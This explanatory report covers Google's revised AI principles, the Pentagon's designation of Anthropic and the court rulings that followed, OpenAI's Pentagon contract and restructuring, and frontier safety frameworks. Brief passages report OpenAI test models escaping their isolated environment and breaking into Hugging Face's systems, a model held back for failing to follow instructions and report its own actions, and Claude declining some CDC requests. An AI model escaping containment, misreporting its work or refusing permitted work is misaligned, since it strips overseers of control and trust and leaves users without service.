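| Weapons | Technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | No specific pledge |
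| Surveillance | Technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | No specific pledge |
| Law and rights | Technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | "Appropriate human oversight" to align its work with those same principles |

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", with companies and governments working together. That is a reason to sell more to the American military, but it doesn't explain why Google would want to be free to help with surveillance that violates accepted norms. The company could say that its remaining commitment to human rights covers such surveillance.

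The old list was also weaker than its reputation suggested. A manager could have argued that it allowed even Project Maven, because the principal purpose of a program that finds vehicles in drone footage isn't to injure people. The list mattered mainly because employees could quote it in disputes with their managers.

By 2025 those employees had less leverage. Google's parent company had announced 12,000 job cuts in 2023, and in April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google's competitors had become more open to military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began offering them Claude through Palantir. Google had shared a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion with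 three other companies since 2022. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency two weeks before the announcement and had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety.

Nobody outside Google can say how much each of these factors mattered. The change of president may explain the timing, but Google had been competing for military business again since 2021, so it had probably been moving toward this decision for some time.

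### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic had never tried to stay out of military work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks its targets without a human decision.

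In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

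Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. That same week, Anthropic loosened its own rules on catastrophic risk in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

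In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February. He defended the ban on fully autonomous weapons by arguing that today's AI is too unreliable to choose targets alone, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. He defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that the law already lets the government buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He added that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

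On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then made the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blocked or dropped Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what this meant for them, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

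On 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. But the negotiations continued, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI agreed

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. These terms sounded similar to the ones Anthropic had just lost government business for insisting on.

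The contract excerpts that OpenAI published the next day were more permissive. The Pentagon could use the models for all lawful purposes, except to direct autonomous weapons where law or its own policy required human control. The policy's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every attack. On surveillance, the contract relied largely on existing law, which Amodei considered out of date.

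OpenAI relied more on engineering. It would run the models only in the cloud, where it could keep its own safety filters, and its security-cleared employees would stay involved. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called this safety layer "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone. But OpenAI could reasonably reply that Anthropic's bans were only written terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing those terms.

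Customers and staff criticised OpenAI at once. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend as some people publicly abandoned ChatGPT. On 2 March Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced new terms. Under these, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban also covered personal data that the government buys commercially, the practice Amodei had complained about. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal a few days later.

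In this case, public criticism does seem to have changed a written commitment within three days. Altman announced changes to the surveillance terms but not to the weapons clause. The word "intentionally" could also exempt data about Americans that the government collects while looking for something else. OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders can't check how the rest affects the published terms. Still, the Pentagon agreed to a limit on purchased data, which makes it doubtful that Anthropic's wording on surveillance was the whole problem.

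### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected government, rather than an unelected company like Anthropic, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president, Congress passes the laws that bind the armed forces, and courts can enforce them. A company that sells the army trucks doesn't choose where the army drives them. If every supplier banned certain missions, officers would have to check private rules that they had no part in making and that a company might interpret differently in a crisis. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans.

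The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, Anthropic's bans protected nobody and only gave a private company a say over military operations.

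Parnell and Amodei were probably talking about different kinds of surveillance. Listening to millions of Americans' phone calls without warrants would be illegal. Buying their location records from a data broker and having an AI model search them may be legal, in which case "all lawful uses" would include it. Someone who trusts Congress to close that legal gap can accept the Pentagon's clause, but anyone who expects this to take years has a reason to want the ban in the contract. The Pentagon would lose little by agreeing to the ban if it has no plans for such surveillance.

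Both sides also worried about reliability. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests, and a model that declines at the wrong moment could get soldiers killed. Thayer (2026) made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that a vendor of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the institute later cited Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI in support of the Pentagon. This is awkward for Anthropic, because its public warnings that these models behave unpredictably make it hard to ask the military to trust Claude's behaviour.

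However, this worry applies to every developer's models. The government's lawyers conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so they were left to argue that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular. Claude did decline some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

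These arguments also support only the Pentagon's freedom to switch to another supplier. Amodei accepted that it could and offered to help with the switch. To defend the designation, the government also has to show why it needed to keep Claude out of its contractors' work.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. Lin heard the challenges to the designation made under a 2010 procurement statute and to Trump's and Hegseth's orders. She suspended that designation and both orders on 26 March, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August.

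Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The two bans had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and recorded no concern about its supply chain. The Pentagon first raised such a risk after the dispute had become public. In a memorandum dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael had also warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no way to do that, and the government then argued only that the company might tamper with a future version.

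The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, but under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the older statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may interfere with a system. The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm, only that Claude's training might constrain military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

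The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

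Both rulings stand for now. Lin's injunction still blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott. But the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts and tell contractors to remove it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will grant it, because the court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

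The disagreement about motive matters to other developers. If Lin is right, Anthropic could perhaps have avoided the designation by keeping its limits without defending them in public. If the appeals court is right, the limits themselves were enough to cause it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, warned that companies will avoid adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The prediction is plausible, but it is too early to know whether any developer has dropped a safeguard for this reason.

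### Leverage, and what each company meant by safety

Google's protesters had leverage because the company needed them more than it needed a $9 million contract. Hegseth had much more leverage because he controlled a large budget, could warn other companies away from Anthropic, and could turn to competitors ready to replace it. Stakeholder theory separates a stakeholder's power from the legitimacy of its demands, and the argument over "lawful use" was about the legitimacy of Hegseth's.

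Anthropic had some leverage too, because the government wanted its product. On 7 April it announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and within weeks senior White House officials and Amodei were discussing how to work together on it. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already using it. Refusing may also have helped Anthropic with other customers. Government lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen since the dispute began, though Lin credited her injunction with limiting the damage. The refusal was still expensive, and Anthropic's case may not show whether a smaller developer could absorb similar losses.

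AI company employees played a smaller part in 2026 than in 2018, when Google's staff won a ban on weapons work from their managers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from Google and OpenAI employees, signed in a personal capacity, that asked the court to protect a ban set by Anthropic, their employers' competitor.

The companies and protesters also defined the safety problem differently. Google's protesters objected to taking part in war at all, which no improvement in the software could fix. Pichai's principles turned that into a question about what a technology is mainly for. Anthropic described autonomous weapons as unreliable and domestic surveillance as inadequately covered by the law, so better models could remove the first objection and new legislation the second. These objections were much narrower than those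 of Google's protesters, and they let Anthropic sell Claude for intelligence work and cyber operations while refusing those two uses. OpenAI presented military use as a matter of obeying the law and keeping technical control of the model.

Anthropic kept both bans and lost its place in Pentagon contracts, at least for now. OpenAI got the contract, with a weaker limit on weapons and a limit on surveillance that it strengthened under criticism. Google dropped its specific pledges without a public ultimatum. None of the three has let an independent auditor check how the military uses its models, and much of that use is classified. Amodei added the qualifier "to our knowledge" when he wrote that the two bans had not got in the way of the military's use of Claude.

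## Who controls OpenAI: former staff, campaigners and attorneys general

Hegseth wanted two restrictions removed from Anthropic's contract. OpenAI's critics have mostly fought over the more basic question of who appoints the people who make such decisions and whose interests those people must serve.

Who controls an organisation depends on its legal form. In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire the chief executive. The directors owe *fiduciary duties*, legal obligations of loyalty and care, to the company and its shareholders. They may postpone a product that fails a safety test, but outsiders have no general right to make them do so. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can sue them for neglecting it. A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors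 must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It capped investors' returns, promised the nonprofit everything above the cap, and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

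In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal authority to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and the board could not run the company without them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

### Agreements that barred criticism

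In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Few other departing employees had spoken so openly, and on 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper explained one reason in Vox. OpenAI had asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

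Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and carried his signature. The signature made his account harder to accept, though it doesn't prove he had read them. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The exceptions were those to whom it had made the same promise.

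Few changes at an AI developer are as easy to trace to outside pressure as this one, because no new law or competitor had forced OpenAI to act. However, an executive told staff that the company had noticed the wording about a month earlier, so it may already have been preparing a correction, though it had not told the people bound by it.

On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the dangers they worried about weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

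1. not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity;
2. to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had largely granted the first request before the letter appeared. It answered the second by pointing to its anonymous hotline, which did not give staff the independent route they wanted. It did not accept the fourth. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but not employees who go to a newspaper. It also requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

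Releasing former staff from their agreements also made it easier for them to oppose OpenAI in court. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left OpenAI in 2023, said he had signed the agreement only to keep his equity. In April 2025 he and eleven other former employees, including Kokotajlo, asked a federal court for permission to file a brief opposing OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure.

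### The plan to take the nonprofit out of control

OpenAI announced its restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes the plan's central sentence, under which a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI’s operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had once expected, and that investors providing that much wanted conventional shares. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that, under investors' conditions, the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless it restructured.

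Not For Private Gain is a campaign whose organisers include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and several lawyers and advocates. In April 2025 it published an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, signed by law professors, Nobel laureates and other former OpenAI employees. The signatories asked the two officials to stop OpenAI's plan and keep the nonprofit in control. They did not think a generous payment to the nonprofit could make up for losing control, because its purpose was to guard the development of AGI, and funding hospitals and schools would not achieve that.

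On 5 May OpenAI dropped this part of the plan. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

The dates suggest that the attorneys general mattered more than the letter did. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published the plan. Rob Bonta of California was asking about the transfer of charitable assets by January, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Jennings's office says in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) that OpenAI changed its proposal after "engagement and prompting" from both attorneys general. Jennings has an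 interest in claiming credit, but Taylor's account matches her office's. The campaigners probably helped by supplying legal arguments and by making it harder for two elected officials to approve the deal quietly.

OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to keep the nonprofit in control. Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing to block the conversion, had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets in February. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover. A charity's power to restrain a company can also protect the company's directors from its shareholders, especially if the same people sit on both boards.

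OpenAI continued to dispute the legal argument. Ten days after the announcement, in a letter to Bonta about a petition against its plans, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its obligations and that a fair account of the facts refuted many of the petition's arguments. It also put pressure on some of its critics. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and one of the campaign's organisers. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was funding its opponents. Calvin denied that Musk was and called the subpoena intimidation.

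### What the attorneys general obtained

Unlike the campaigners, Bonta and Jennings could each have sued to block the restructuring, and about half of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank depended on its completion. Under Delaware law, Jennings also represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring proceed on 28 October 2025, subject to conditions. The California Department of Justice (2025) published its conditions in a memorandum of understanding signed by both sides, and Delaware set out its own in a similar statement. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and compared them with the December plan. The table shows the main differences.

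| Issue | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 | What campaigners wanted but did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | Nonprofit has only a minority shareholder's vote | Nonprofit alone appoints them and can remove them | Sole power for the nonprofit to remove them |
| What directors must consider | Mission balanced against profit | Only the mission, in safety and security decisions | The same rule for other decisions, such as lobbying |
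| Halting a release | No role for the nonprofit | A nonprofit committee can halt it | A public definition of the committee's powers |
| Control of AGI | No special right for the nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit | The nonprofit's earlier right to govern AGI |
| Profits above the old cap | Not mentioned | Cap removed; nonprofit gets 26 per cent of the shares and a right to more | The nonprofit's claim to everything above the cap |

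Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On the shareholdings of October 2025, and assuming one vote per share, that would be difficult without the nonprofit's support. Other investors and employees held 74 per cent of the shares, so about nine-tenths of those shares would have to be voted together. They could not reach two-thirds without Microsoft, which held 27 per cent. Removing directors without the nonprofit's support will become easier if new share issues dilute its stake.

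Under California's memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors on the nonprofit's board, oversees safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of OpenAI's models. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and must receive the information its directors receive.

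Most of this predated the agreements. OpenAI created the committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's public criticism, with Altman as a member. Altman left it that September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board. In *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an Associated Press interview carried by The Independent, Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. The attorneys general made those powers harder to remove. Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could have abolished the committee by a vote, but doing so now would break an agreement with California that neither side can end alone.

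It is still hard for outsiders to tell what powers the committee has. The memorandum ties the committee's approval right to "current practice" and its authority to a board resolution of 15 September 2024. OpenAI had not published that resolution when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment. OpenAI must notify California before it makes material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not explicitly give Bonta the power to veto them.

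The memorandum also requires OpenAI to publish a report on its mission every year, make senior executives available to Bonta's office every quarter, and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control. A San Francisco court decides any disputes between the two sides, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and gives campaigners no right to enforce it. OpenAI must also publish its 2018 Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

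OpenAI offered to keep its headquarters in California, and this commitment is the memorandum's first numbered term. Asianet Newsable relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman gave Bonta this assurance himself and that it helped to win approval. California gained jobs and tax revenue, which are unrelated to AI safety. Bonta could answer that a charity is easier to supervise if it stays in the state.

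### The word "safely"

American nonprofits state their mission each year in a tax filing. In its filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, released in November 2025, it said only that its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed the change and took it as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety.

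Gioino reports that OpenAI, in announcing the restructuring, said it had rephrased its mission. It planned to achieve the mission mainly by building safe AGI and sharing the benefits, and said the words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". This explanation has some merit. The shorter sentence closely matches OpenAI's 2018 Charter, so OpenAI did not invent it for the restructuring. The word "safely" appears only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although earlier ones mentioned "safe AI technology". The filing also dropped the phrase about financial return, which may be the more revealing change for a company preparing to reward shareholders.

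The wording could matter in court. Under the October terms, directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. If the mission is simply to benefit humanity, a director could argue in good faith that an early release would benefit more people than a delay. Ebrahim fears that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission statement mentions it. Jennings's office appears to read the mission more broadly, describing it as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. A court might accept that reading, but it would have been easier to defend under the old wording.

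### The committee in 2026

Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee had several reasons to act in 2026. In July, OpenAI models being tested escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training later that summer and again in September.

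The clearest chance to see the committee at work came on 28 September, when OpenAI said it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Neither report mentions the committee. The committee may have asked for the delay in private, or Jain's team may have made the decision before the committee needed to. The delay is evidence that OpenAI was willing to hold back a model, but it can't be credited to the committee.

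The Hugging Face break-in happened before any release, so a committee that only approved or rejected finished models could not have prevented it. But California's memorandum also covers "model development", so the way OpenAI ran its tests was part of the committee's job. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee had reviewed those tests.

Kolter's committee had four members when the attorneys general approved the deal, all of them part-time directors. They depend on OpenAI's staff to run tests and report problems, so it matters whether the company still has its preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophic harm. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, records OpenAI's reply that it still exists. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first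 year, treats the team as dissolved and claims that the memorandum requires OpenAI to staff the committee properly. The memorandum contains no such rule, but it does oblige the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. The nonprofit's board has the final word on what those are, so the directors could hire experts for the committee.

### Enforceable duties and unchanged incentives

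Under the old structure, the attorneys general could sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting its mission, but they would have had to prove a breach of a broad duty. Now they can also check whether OpenAI has published a report, filled a board seat or left the committee's powers unchanged. Not For Private Gain still thinks the restructuring contradicts OpenAI's charitable mission, but accepts that the new arrangement could produce more supervision in practice, even though the nonprofit controls less of the business than before.

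One of those terms gave the nonprofit until late October 2026 to find a second director who did not also serve on the company's board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions and later worked on AI safety for the US government. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the timing as a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The deadline is enough to explain why OpenAI appointed someone, but not why it chose a well-known safety researcher. Public alarm that summer may have influenced the choice.

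Critics of the deal reply that the people and their incentives are much the same. After Christiano's appointment, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. Three of the committee's four members did too when the terms took effect. By law, they must ignore profit when they vote on safety, but they are expected to pursue it in their other meetings. California requires annual training on how to separate the two roles, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. Experts told CalMatters that the company could still end up making the decisions (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

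The nonprofit has a financial incentive too. Besides its 26 per cent stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, it will receive an undisclosed number of extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17 per cent a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. Even if the money would fund charity, the nonprofit is not a neutral judge of whether to slow down, because it gains from faster growth.

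The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, and its failure is better support for Weissman's conclusion than the reason he gives. The October terms left employees who own shares with a reason to oppose a long delay, but added an outside official who can go to court. That would have done little to help the 2023 board, whose problem was a threatened mass resignation, but it could make directors more careful about ignoring a warning from their own safety staff.

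Both attorneys general are now investigating OpenAI. Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other cybersecurity risks. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) does not invoke the memorandum or mention the committee. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards since the incident (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Jennings's office followed with its own subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Either office could ask for the committee's records, which would show what Kolter and his colleagues knew about the tests before July and whether they had tried to change them.

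## Catastrophic risk: from expert warnings to company frameworks

OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release even when the model stays within the risk thresholds set in the company's frontier safety framework. Other developers have similar frameworks. They deal with possible catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its developer can no longer control. When companies wrote the first frameworks in 2023, no such catastrophe had happened, so there were no victims to sue or organise a boycott. The pressure came from experts, including some who ran AI companies, who warned about future catastrophes.

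### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write safety rules that independent experts would audit. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others. No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't start for some time, but he did not say that the letter had changed his plans. He also complained that it lacked technical detail.

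On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. Their concern came partly from their own thinking, not only from campaigners. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about how to develop AI safely.

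Some critics thought this suited the companies. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on an earlier paper about language models had already objected to the pause letter, arguing that talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from the harm AI companies were already doing. Their worry is reasonable if attention is as limited as Hilgartner and Bosk argued. Companies are also more comfortable with a future danger than with a fault in a current product, because nobody can yet sue them over the future danger. But Altman wrote his blog post before there was any product he could have wanted to protect, so his concern was probably sincere, even if it later became convenient.

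The White House then asked AI companies for commitments, and on 21 July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release. The tests would include checking whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The companies also agreed to protect the files that contain a trained model. The agreement set no penalties. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average was just over half the available points.

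### How a framework works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Such a framework is a promise that if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, the company won't go further until it has certain protections in place.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal version as a pair of thresholds:

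$R \ge r \;\Rightarrow\; C \ge c$

Here $R$ is a measurement of risk, such as a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, and $r$ is the level at which the company must act. $C$ measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of dangerous requests they block, and $c$ is the level $C$ has to reach. A company that can't raise $C$ to $c$ should pause development or deployment until it can. Companies should also choose $r$ and $c$ so that the remaining risk stays below the most they are willing to accept, with a margin in case a model improves unexpectedly.

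When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological or similar weapon. To test for this, Anthropic asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, so it applied the stricter safeguards. These included programs that scan conversations for dangerous weapons information and block it, and tighter controls on access to the model's files.

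The framework changed the product here, so it was more than a statement of good intentions. But the example also shows how much Anthropic decides for itself, since it wrote the threshold, designed the test and interpreted the result. Interpreting the result took judgment, because "significantly" has no numerical definition and a good written plan does not show that someone could build a working weapon.

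### Who moved first

| Date | Event | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | A campaigning nonprofit |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction-risk statement | A research nonprofit; company leaders signed |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | The US government |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company, with a nonprofit's help |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first version | The company |
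| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | The company |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | The British and South Korean governments |
| 10 July 2025 | EU code of practice, final version | The European Commission |
| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 becomes law | The state |
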